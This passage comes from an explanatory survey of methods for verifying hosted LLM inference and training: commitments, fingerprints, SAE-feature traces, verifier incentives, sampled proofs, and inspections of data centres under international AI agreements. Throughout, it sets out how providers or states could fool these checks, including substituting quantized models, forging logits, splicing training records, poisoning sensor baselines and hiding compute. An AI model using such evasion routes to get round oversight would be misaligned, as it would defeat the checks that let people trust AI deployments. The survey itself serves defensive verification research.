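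Token-DiFR can use ordinary customer requests as tests, so the provider can't recognize a test by its content. But if only auditors send seeds, the provider can identify the tests by their seeds. To prevent this, every customer would have to send a seed, or the provider would have to attach one to every answer. A provider that chooses its own seeds can pick among several answers, so the safest arrangement is probably for the customer's software to generate a new seed automatically for each request, whether or not anyone plans to check the answer.

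### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, which Karvonen and colleagues didn't test. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the original version, the large model either accepts a proposed token or rejects it and draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token. The answers follow the same probabilities as if the large model had generated them alone, and generation is often two to three times faster.

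With speculative decoding, the same seed can lead to a different text, because the result also depends on what the draft model proposes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record whether the large model accepted, replaced or added each token. The verifier would then replay the text through both models and calculate how likely each token was, given the seed and the recorded step. This adds little computation, since the draft model is small. But the verifier would need the draft model's weights, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check.

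A different form of speculative decoding could avoid these complications. According to *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026), Daliri and colleagues developed a version in 2025 where the large model and the seed alone determine the text. The draft model affects only the speed, so a verifier could calculate the usual Token-DiFR score without knowing which draft model the provider used.

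## Committing to internal values and opening some at random

TOPLOC and DiFR need a verifier that can run the whole model. A verifier can often manage with much less if the provider commits to the values inside the network and then reveals a few of them. CommitLLM works this way, but it relies on 8-bit integers and secret test vectors. Several other systems need neither. They share this order of events:

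1. The provider runs the model and keeps the internal values.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over them and sends the root.
3. The verifier, or a public lottery, picks random positions.
4. The provider opens those positions.

The root fixes the values but doesn't show that they are correct, so the verifier must check the ones it receives. It can recompute an opened value from the values that feed into it, or compare it with values from honest runs or from its own run of the model.

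### A random path from output to input

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the verifier recomputes the opened values. It stores only the root of a Merkle tree over the weights, which someone it trusts must compute once after training.

The method treats a network as layers of neurons, each holding one activation. A neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function φ:

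a_j = φ(w_1j·a_1 + w_2j·a_2 + ...).

The verifier starts at a random neuron in the output layer. The provider opens that neuron's activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the corresponding weights. The verifier recomputes the neuron's activation from its inputs and weights and compares the result with the committed value. It then picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, continuing back to the network's input, which the verifier knows.

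Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no nonlinear function. The promised weights are (1, 1) for the first hidden neuron, (2, 1) for the second and (1, 2) for the output. For the input (1, 2), the hidden values should be 3 and 4, and the output 3 + 2·4 = 11. Suppose the provider instead runs a model that changes the second hidden neuron's weights to (2, 0). The hidden values are then 3 and 2, and the output is 3 + 2·2 = 7.

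The verifier recomputes the output from the committed hidden values and gets 7, which matches. If it then picks the first hidden neuron, it gets 1 + 2 = 3, which also matches, and the provider passes. If it picks the second, it gets 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 instead of the committed 2 and rejects. Checking one path therefore catches this provider half the time.

Checking a path is more complicated than checking isolated neurons, but a path includes a neuron from every layer. Anchuri and colleagues found that different models have similar activations in the early layers, so they expect many isolated checks there to pass even if the provider ran the wrong model. A path also ends at the true input, so the provider can't pass by running the model correctly on a different prompt.

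Attention doesn't fit the formula, so to check it the verifier would also need the keys and values of earlier tokens.

### Cost compared with a full proof

For Llama 2 7B, the provider commits to 192 tables of activations, each with a row of 4,096 numbers for every token. When the model multiplies activations by a weight matrix, the provider commits only to the input activations. For steps that process each number separately, it commits to the output. It hashes whole rows instead of single numbers. The test used 64 tokens, giving 12,288 rows, or about 100 MB in a 16-bit format. In a single hash tree over all the rows, 14 hashes (448 bytes) connect a row to the root.

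Anchuri and colleagues timed their method and the full proof system zkLLM on the same computer, which had an RTX 3090 GPU:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 5.8 ms for the commitment, 0.007 ms per opening | 388.3 s |
| Data sent | about 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Verifier's time | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |

The provider's work shrinks by a factor of more than 60,000, while the data grows about 19-fold. Half of the 3.4 MB is weights, so a company that keeps its model secret would reveal a little of it with every audit.

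### Trace separation

A path covers only a tiny part of the network, so it would nearly always miss a cheat that changed just a few neurons. The security argument therefore assumes that running a different model changes many of them. Anchuri and colleagues call this assumption trace separation, where a trace is the list of all activations in one run. Their theorem has two conditions:

- **Separation.** Whenever two models' outputs for the same query differ by at least δ_out, their traces differ by at least δ_trace, except with probability ε_sep.
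- **A good test.** The verifier's test rejects any trace that differs from the correct one by at least δ_trace, except with probability ε_test.

If both conditions hold, a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's genuine activations has a probability of at most ε_sep + ε_test of getting a clearly different output accepted. Nobody has proved that neural networks satisfy the first condition, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

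The main experiment compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, whose weights differ from the original's by about 5%. On 25 short texts, Anchuri and colleagues fed both models' activations through the chat model's weights and measured how far apart the results were at random neurons. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. They also compared two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels. The smallest average difference on any of 176,100 paths was 0.070.

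These numbers measure how much the two models' activations differ, but the verifier compares the committed activations with ones it recomputes. In the small example, the experiment would record a difference of 4 at the output, because the right answer is 11 and the promised weights turn the other model's hidden values into 7. The verifier doesn't know the right answer, and it also gets 7 from those hidden values, so it finds no difference from the committed 7. It would probably still notice the swap between the two Llama models, because their attention and other large matrices differ by about 6%. That should shift each recomputed activation by a similar percentage, far more than bf16 rounding does.

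The published test accepts only exact equality, which floating-point computation on GPUs can't guarantee even in honest runs. Anchuri and colleagues give no false-positive rate for honest runs on different hardware. One of their attacks shows that a looser tolerance can let forgeries through. On a three-layer toy network, they worked backwards from an output to activations that would produce it. None of these forgeries passed in every layer with a tolerance of 0.0001, but 73% did with a tolerance of 0.1. In bf16, the final rounding step alone can shift an activation between 1 and 2 by 0.004, so a practical tolerance would have to be well above 0.0001.

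### When the substitute is a close relative

Trace separation is most likely to fail when the substitute is closer to the promised model than the two Llama versions are to each other. For instance, eight-bit integer weights change a matrix product by only 0.4 to 0.9%. If such differences stay within the tolerance, the provider can run the 8-bit copy for every request, commit to that copy's real activations and pass the check on any path the verifier names, so checking more paths wouldn't help.

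A provider could do the same with a copy it has fine-tuned slightly to favour a product. The theorem offers no protection if the outputs differ by less than δ_out, yet a small shift in the logits can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Anchuri and colleagues suggest measuring the separation for five to ten likely substitutes, including quantized ones, and setting the thresholds based on the closest one. That would show which substitutes the test can catch, but it wouldn't make the others detectable.

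### Forged activations

A dishonest provider can commit to values it didn't compute. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces for Llama 2 7B in two ways. In the first attack, they searched for made-up input activations that would lead the model to a given output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the average difference from the true activations never fell below 0.37. In the second, they swapped the highest and lowest logits and adjusted the activations near the input to produce this false result. This forgery came much closer, with a smallest difference of 0.031.

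A simpler forgery would probably work better. The provider can keep all the genuine activations and swap only the two logits. Llama 2 has 32,000 logits, so a random path starts at one of the two altered ones with probability 1/16,000. The verifier could always check the logit of the chosen token, but then the provider could lower the logit of the right token so that the runner-up wins. The verifier would then need about 96,000 random paths to find the one altered logit with 95% confidence. At 3.4 MB each, those paths would total more than 300 GB, over 20 times the size of the model.

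This trick could also hide a cheaper model. The provider would generate the text with the cheaper model, run the promised model on that text once, and edit a logit wherever the two models disagree. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that checking a single path detects one altered neuron in a layer of N with probability only 1/N. They call protection against arbitrary forgeries in language models an open problem.

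They offer a stronger check for cases where two providers answer the same query and at least one is honest. Both providers number their activations in order and commit to each one together with a hash of all the earlier ones. If their answers differ, a referee compares the commitments in the middle of the sequence. If these differ, the first disagreement is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. The referee keeps halving the range in this way until it finds the first neuron on which the providers disagree, and recomputes only that one. For the 50 million activations in the 64-token test, this takes 26 steps. The check finds even a single altered value, but the arithmetic must be exactly reproducible, because otherwise the search would usually end at a harmless rounding difference.

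### Committing to features instead of activations

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), the provider commits to much less data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers use SAEs to interpret language models because many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a grammatical role or a topic.

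The provider feeds the activations from one layer, about halfway through the model, into a public sparse autoencoder. For each token, it keeps the 32 strongest features and their values. It puts these lists into a Merkle tree, together with hashes of the prompt and the answer. The verifier opens random positions and compares the features with published reference values, which come from honest runs on 96 test prompts. It divides each difference by that feature's normal noise and averages the results. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rejects any average above 1.509.

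Liu tested 33 attacks, and the verifier rejected all of them. Some simply replaced the model and used a linear map to translate the substitute's activations into those of the promised model. Others also fine-tuned the substitute to imitate them. The table shows some of the results:

| Promised model | Substitute | Score | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | four other models, translated | 52 to 81 | 35 to 54 |
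| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned (best attack) | 4.19 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | its chat version, fine-tuned | 105.9 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B, translated | 283 | 260 |
| Gemma 2 9B | chat version of Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 43.7 | 40 |

The main groups of attacks on Qwen3-1.7B had 48 trials each, so their true detection rate is probably at least 93%. None of the 33 attacks used a quantized copy of the promised model, the substitution that would be hardest to detect.

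Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so the reported false-positive rate of 0 out of 112 was guaranteed. If later honest runs behave similarly, about one in 113 will exceed the threshold. An earlier threshold of 1.13 came from 64 runs. Adding 48 runs with other GPU kernels raised the highest score to 1.509, so at least one honest run would have failed the earlier test.

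Another result raises doubts about the comparison. Liu calculated that a provider could score no lower than 44 on Qwen3-1.7B, far above the threshold, if it invented its 32 features without running the model. But the calculation covers every possible list of 32 features, including an honest one, and honest runs scored at most 1.509. The honest scores must therefore come from a different comparison, presumably between each test prompt and its own reference values. In that case, a provider that recognizes a test prompt could copy the published values and pass, and even an honest provider might fail on an ordinary conversation, which activates other features.

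Liu's method is meant to fix a weakness in SVIP, which lets a provider serve customers with a cheap model and use the promised one only to answer the check. In a comparison using 11 substitute models, this trick fooled an SVIP-style check every time, while Liu's verifier caught all 11. But the provider ran both models only in the SVIP test. It could also run both under Liu's protocol and commit to the promised model's features.

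Liu argues that this would save nothing, because it took 97% as long as honest service on the one server tested. A provider could probably do it in much less time, because it can process the finished text in one prefill and stop at the layer the check uses, about halfway through the model. Because the check uses only that layer, it can't detect changes to later ones.

The method itself adds little overhead. Making the commitments adds 18.5% to the processing time for a single request and at most 2.1% when the server handles 32 at once. The provider sends 224 bytes per request.

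### Verifiers who might not do the work

A verifier that reruns the text itself needs no reference values, but it may skip the rerun. In a network that pays strangers to verify each other's work, most answers are honestly computed, so a verifier can approve everything without checking and still collect its fee. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by requiring verifiers to commit to their own internal values.

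VeriLLM divides a model into segments of consecutive layers and assigns each segment to a group of machines. A lottery that anyone can check picks one machine per group as the provider and several as verifiers. The check then runs as follows:

1. The provider commits to its segment's output for every token.
2. Each verifier runs the finished text through the same segment as one prefill and commits to its own values for the last token.
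3. Only then does it receive the provider's values. It compares them with its own and commits to a verdict.
4. A second lottery picks some entries of the last token's vector, and the verifiers must open them.

A verifier that approved the answer must show values close to the provider's. If most verifiers rejected it, their values must be close to one another. A verifier that did no work has no suitable values to open and loses part of its deposit. Verification requests look the same as ordinary ones, so a machine can't easily tell when it is acting as a verifier.

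Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, but one of their measurements is higher. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 ms and the verifier's prefill took 33 ms, or 2.6%. Each verifier repeats this work, so three verifiers add nearly 8%. The ratio is probably this low because the test generated one answer at a time. Prefill has a much smaller advantage over generation on busy servers.

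The tolerance works much like TOPLOC's. Wang and colleagues compared 3,584 hidden values that Qwen2.5-7B produced on an Apple M4 and on an RTX 5090. Only one exponent differed. When they replaced the model on the RTX 5090 with a 4-bit version, about 600 exponents differed. With their thresholds, a verifier catches 99.85% of the attacks they tested and rejects 1.9% of honest work. A majority vote among verifiers reduces these false positives, but perhaps not by much, because all verifiers compare their results with the same provider's values. If the provider's hardware is unusual, they may all reject its work.

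### What VeriLLM's incentives assume

The argument that honesty pays rests on three assumptions:

- More than half of all potential verifiers are honest, and whether one is honest doesn't depend on the others.
- Honest results almost always lie within a small distance ρ of the true result.
- A verifier that skips the work can only guess, and its guess almost never lands within 3ρ.

Even when most verifiers in the network are honest, a random committee can have a dishonest majority. If 40% of verifiers are dishonest, this happens 35% of the time with a committee of three. VeriLLM therefore lets a provider appeal a rejection to a larger committee. In the example payments, a provider earns 6 units for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one. An appeal costs another 8, which the provider gets back if it wins. A provider therefore has reason to appeal only if it expects to win, as an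 honest one can.

The larger committee can require a lot of computation. According to the formula in *VeriLLM*, it needs 15 members to be right 99% of the time if 90% of verifiers are honest, and 231 if only 60% are. Each verifier does 2.6% as much work as the original inference, so 231 verifiers do about six times as much.

The assumption of independence fails if one owner runs many of the machines or if several verifiers share a single computation. The assumption about guessing leaves out approximations, such as running an 8-bit copy of the model, which takes less work than the verifier is supposed to do and may still produce values that are close enough to pass. The example payments also don't include what an outvoted verifier earns by appealing, so it is unclear who would challenge a wrong answer that a dishonest committee has accepted.

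### Full proofs for a few answers

All these checks depend on a tolerance or a statistical comparison. A full cryptographic proof gives stronger evidence, and it becomes practical if the provider proves only a small sample of its work. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *IMMACULATE*, which they designed for companies that keep their models secret.

The company first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. It then serves customers with its normal floating-point engine and commits to the logits behind every token. A trusted auditor sends requests that look like ordinary customers' requests. For each one, the company must prove, without revealing the weights, how far its committed logits are from the full-precision model's logits on the same text.

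The check tolerates noise because the company proves the size of the difference instead of exact equality. Over many audits, ordinary rounding produces a narrow range of small differences. Quantization widens this range, and using another model produces much larger differences. Guo and colleagues report that normal service slows down by less than 1%.

*IMMACULATE* also covers fraudulent token billing, which the other checks don't. Companies often hide a model's intermediate reasoning but charge for its tokens, so they could bill for tokens the model never produced. Guo and colleagues treat the invented tokens as extra steps that the promised model wouldn't have taken, which makes this fraud a form of model substitution.

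In their example, a company cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit detects only 1% of the bad answers. The auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching the company. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so these audits would cost about $190, although proofs about a full-precision model may well cost more. If the company cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000. Guo and colleagues assume a rate of at least 10%, reasoning that rarer cheating wouldn't save enough money to be worthwhile.

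A provider can also prove only a sample of the segments in one answer's computation, as in *Seal, Then Sample*. This method suits a customer who cares about one particular answer, but it will usually miss a change confined to a single segment. An audit under *IMMACULATE* avoids this problem by covering the whole answer.

But under *IMMACULATE*, the company proves only the answers it gave to the auditor, so it can recognize a particular customer by their account and cheat them without any risk of failing an audit.

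## Inspecting a declared data centre under an AI agreement

States that agree to limit AI development may have to declare which models their data centres run and train. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 AI chips, and says that most of them serve two approved models to the public and the rest train a third. A rival state wants to confirm this without repeating months of computation. Here the provider is the state that operates the site, together with its companies, and the verifier is the rival state.

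In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other. (Amodo develops some of them itself.)

The verifier needs to know more than a customer does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

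- Did the declared models and outputs come about as claimed?
- Do they comply with the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Are there hidden data centres?

Freivalds' check, fingerprints and random openings help only with the first question. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually answer all four, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they describe. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort.

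### Shavit's plan for training runs

Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way to monitor large training runs. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the model weights in its memory and record a hash of them. The moments must be random because otherwise the provider could swap in harmless weights just before each recording.

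The provider would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). Inspectors would choose a random sample of chips from a registry of all advanced chips, visit them, read the hashes, and ask for the transcript that explains them. They would test a transcript by rerunning a few segments between checkpoints and checking whether they got nearly the same weights.

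Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year at a provider with 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take 24,300 inspections. Covering ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors and 232,000 chip inspections a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), though one visit to a data centre could cover many chips.

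Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. For example, a state with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat their built-in protections, so inspectors would have to check the chips for physical damage afterwards. Several newer proposals avoid this problem by recording activity from outside the chips.

### One inspection from start to finish

The most detailed recent plan is Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026). An inspection would have five steps:

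1. **Recording.** Devices on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world hash all traffic as it passes. The verifier receives the hashes immediately, as a commitment, and the provider stores the traffic.
2. **Declaration.** The provider states which hashes belong to which job, such as a prompt and its answer.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the provider must produce the data behind them.
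4. **Replay.** Computers in a sealed environment inside the provider's facility rerun the job and compare the results.
5. **Verdict.** A short result leaves the environment, and both sides receive the same copy.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are misreported, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it. Their recording device would also rewrite the timing of data packets and any header fields that the provider could fill freely, since these could carry the results of secret work. The device exists only as a design, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

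The provider keeps the secret weights throughout. They enter the sealed environment, but only the verdict leaves it. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment to the weights wouldn't be enough for Freivalds' check, because the verifier has to multiply the weights themselves by a random vector. CommitLLM and Maverick avoid this problem by using models with public weights, but a state may not want to publish its models' weights.

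The proposals differ most on whose hardware to trust. Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster", as do Baker and colleagues. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the provider controls what information leaves the building. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have verified. In a draft, Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to make an advanced chip that two rival states both trust, and so proposes that each side bring its own computer and a third party add another. A result would leave only if all three computers produced it. Both sides would still have to trust a few simple parts, such as the fused glass fibres that split the light signal, but they could examine these under a microscope.

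A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to rerun a large model. In Cankaya's draft, the trusted computer passes the work to a fast, untrusted AI chip without revealing the result the provider claimed, so the chip can't just return that result. Slalom divides the work in much the same way. Adding Freivalds' check to Cankaya's scheme would take little extra computation, and the trusted computer would then no longer rely on hiding the claimed result from the chip.

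The table shows what the cheap checks contribute to each step and what has to be in place already:

| Step | What cheap checks supply | What they presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | hashes that fix the record | no cable or radio link bypasses the devices |
| Declaration | nothing | the provider lists every job |
| Challenge | a small sample with a known chance of detection | the provider can't predict the sample, and refusing counts as failure |
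| Replay | less work, through fingerprints, shared seeds or Freivalds' check | genuine weights, known settings and a computer the verifier trusts |
| Verdict | pass or fail for the sampled jobs | an agreed response to a failure |

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on the main parts of a first version of the inspection: declared work, devices added to existing data centres, and a verification cluster with limited output. Researchers have tested some parts separately, such as Cankaya's bit-exact emulator, but not the whole inspection.

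### Three products per training step

The same matrix test can check training. When a model answers a prompt, each linear layer multiplies its weights W by its inputs X, which have one column per token. During training, the layer needs three products:

1. **Output.** The layer computes Y = WX, as it does when answering a prompt.
2. **Input gradient.** The training program measures the model's error and works backwards through the layers. It gives each layer a matrix G, which shows how the error would change if each entry of Y changed slightly. The layer computes WᵀG and passes it to the layer before.
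3. **Weight gradient.** The layer computes D = GXᵀ, which shows how the error would change with each weight.

An optimizer then uses the weight gradient D to adjust the weights. The verifier can test all three products with random vectors. To test D, it draws a random vector r and compares G(Xᵀr) with Dr.

If all the matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, one test takes 3/4,096, or about 0.07%, as many multiplications as the product. Testing all three products takes the same share of their combined multiplications. Veit's measurements showed that the test takes a larger share of the time on real GPUs, especially in bf16, the usual format for training.

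A verifier that answers the first of Baker and colleagues' questions by rerunning segments must do much more work. If a run has 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10^25 operations, that is about as much computation as training GPT-3 took. Freivalds' check would reduce the arithmetic to a small fraction of this, but the verifier would need the matrices. For one layer and 4,096 tokens, the three products involve six matrices, or about 200 MB in bf16. The provider would have to commit to this data during training and store it until the inspection.

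### Why stored vectors help less in training

The stored vector v = rᵀW is valid only while W stays fixed. In training, it is out of date after one step.

With the simplest optimizer, the verifier could update v cheaply. This optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple η of the gradient, so the new value is

rᵀ(W − ηD) = v − η·rᵀD,

and the verifier already computes rᵀD if it tests D from the left. But large training runs commonly use Adam or a similar optimizer, which scales each entry of the gradient according to that entry's own history. The value of rᵀD doesn't determine the result, so the verifier has to compute rᵀW again from the full weights.

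The extra arithmetic is small because a training step processes many tokens at once. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, computing a new rᵀW takes 1/4,096 as many multiplications as computing WX. The bigger drawback is that the verifier needs the current weights for every step it checks, so it can no longer delete them and keep two short vectors per matrix. However, it can draw a new r after the provider has committed to each step, so it has no long-term secret to protect.

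Rounding may cause more trouble in training than in inference. A provider could push every gradient in the same direction while staying within the tolerance for rounding error. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so thousands of small permitted changes might add up to a different model.

### Correct training on the wrong data

Freivalds' check shows that the provider multiplied W by X correctly, but not which text X came from. If a provider secretly trains on documents about weapons, all three products in every layer are still correct. As with a prompt, the verifier has to start from the declared data and follow it through the network. It must also confirm that each training step starts with the weights the previous step produced.

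Shavit suggests that the provider commit to the data and settings before training begins, and generate the starting weights from a short seed. The provider would then find it hard to invent a false training history that leads to the recorded weights. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model produces its own training data as it trains.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to fake a training history:

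- **Spliced records.** The provider joins parts of different runs and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except at the joins. If there is one false join among 10,000 segments, a sample of 300 misses it 97% of the time. A cheap test of every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, would work better.
- **Rigged code.** The declared program copies finished weights that the provider has hidden in the "data". Rerunning the program gives exactly the declared result. The verifier could require the program to have the structure of ordinary training and replace its gradient calculation with a trusted one.
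- **Made-up data.** The provider constructs or reorders training examples so that they lead to the desired weights. Requiring a random order makes this much harder. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint remembers the declared recent examples unusually well, as a model normally does after training on them.

The proof-of-training-data research that Baker and colleagues draw on tested some of these defences, but only in limited experiments. The defences are also rules of thumb, so a provider may find an attack that none of them covers.

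### Spare capacity and hidden sites

A correct job may have used less computing time than the provider declared. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that even checking every segment doesn't prove how much physical computation took place. A customer wouldn't mind if the provider found a faster way to get the same numbers, but it matters under an agreement because the provider could use the time saved to train a secret model.

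Baker and colleagues therefore propose compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. This is difficult because nobody knows exactly how efficiently a provider uses its chips. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips can do 10^15 operations per second, and the declared work for a month amounts to 40% of the maximum. If the verifier accepts 40% as normal, a provider that actually reaches 50% could do the declared work with 80,000 chips and secretly use the other 20,000. Those could do 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the month, ten times what Google used to train its model PaLM. If the verifier assumes 50% instead, an honest provider that reaches only 40% appears to be hiding a fifth of its capacity.

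Sensors could narrow this gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current of one H200 while it ran a small model. A detector trained only on declared inference and idling caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would mean over 11,000 false alarms an hour.

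The provider could also corrupt the recordings that set the alarm threshold. Adding about 90 seconds of training to a roughly half-hour recording completely hid one kind of secret training. The detector still recognized openly declared training, so testing it on that would not have revealed the problem.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance (2026)* describes a method that measures a GPU's use by having it multiply large matrices, and checks the products with Freivalds' test. A chip that is busy with secret work should take longer to return the products. Cankaya's draft describes a related idea, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for another model, and then asks for parts of the data back.

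None of these methods can find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. The proposed remedies are mostly physical or human:

- Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave, which Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say could begin immediately.
- Auditors could direct live video tours of data centres, one of the methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports (2026)*.
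- States could track chips from the factory onwards, as Shavit and Baker and colleagues propose.
- Whistleblowers could report secret work, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests.
- States could also look for unauthorized sites from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* lists ten detection methods, some of which need no access.

A correctly executed job can also serve a forbidden purpose, because an approved model computes the same way whether it helps design a vaccine or a weapon. To detect this, Cankaya's draft would have AI inspectors read sampled prompts and answers inside the sealed environment. Judging the model itself is also difficult because, in MIRI's view, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

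### Should rivals rely on cheap checks?

The best argument for random checks is that a state breaking an agreement usually wants to go unnoticed, so the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cankaya's draft adopts the standard condition for deterrence: the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain. Random checks can meet this condition without covering most of the work. The provider also has to commit before it knows which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can recheck old records later with better tests.

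The argument depends on a failed check being convincing evidence of cheating. Prime Intellect's system wrongly penalized about one answer in 108,000, which is excellent for a marketplace. But at 11,000 checks a day, the same rate would produce a false accusation against an honest state about every ten days. One commenter on Cankaya's draft objects that a cheating state could stay within the range of these false alarms and teach the verifier to ignore them. Exact replay would remove the false alarms caused by rounding, but not those caused by AI inspectors misjudging a prompt's purpose.

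Another commenter warns that strict requirements for repeatable computation would drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replies that inference software is already repeatable under fixed conditions. Training is harder to make repeatable. Cankaya accepts the related objection that states need a trustworthy system for tracking chips, but leaves it out of the draft as a mainly political problem.

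How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the agreement forbids. Cankaya estimates in a draft that 100 GPUs could produce full proofs for about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, assuming a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That would be strong evidence against a large, secret AI service. But the fleet answers 17 billion requests a day, so nearly 4.8 million forbidden requests could still go unnoticed, and a weapons programme might need only a few hundred.

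Sampling works better for enforcing a ban on very large training runs, because such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But the methods for checking training are less mature, so Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.
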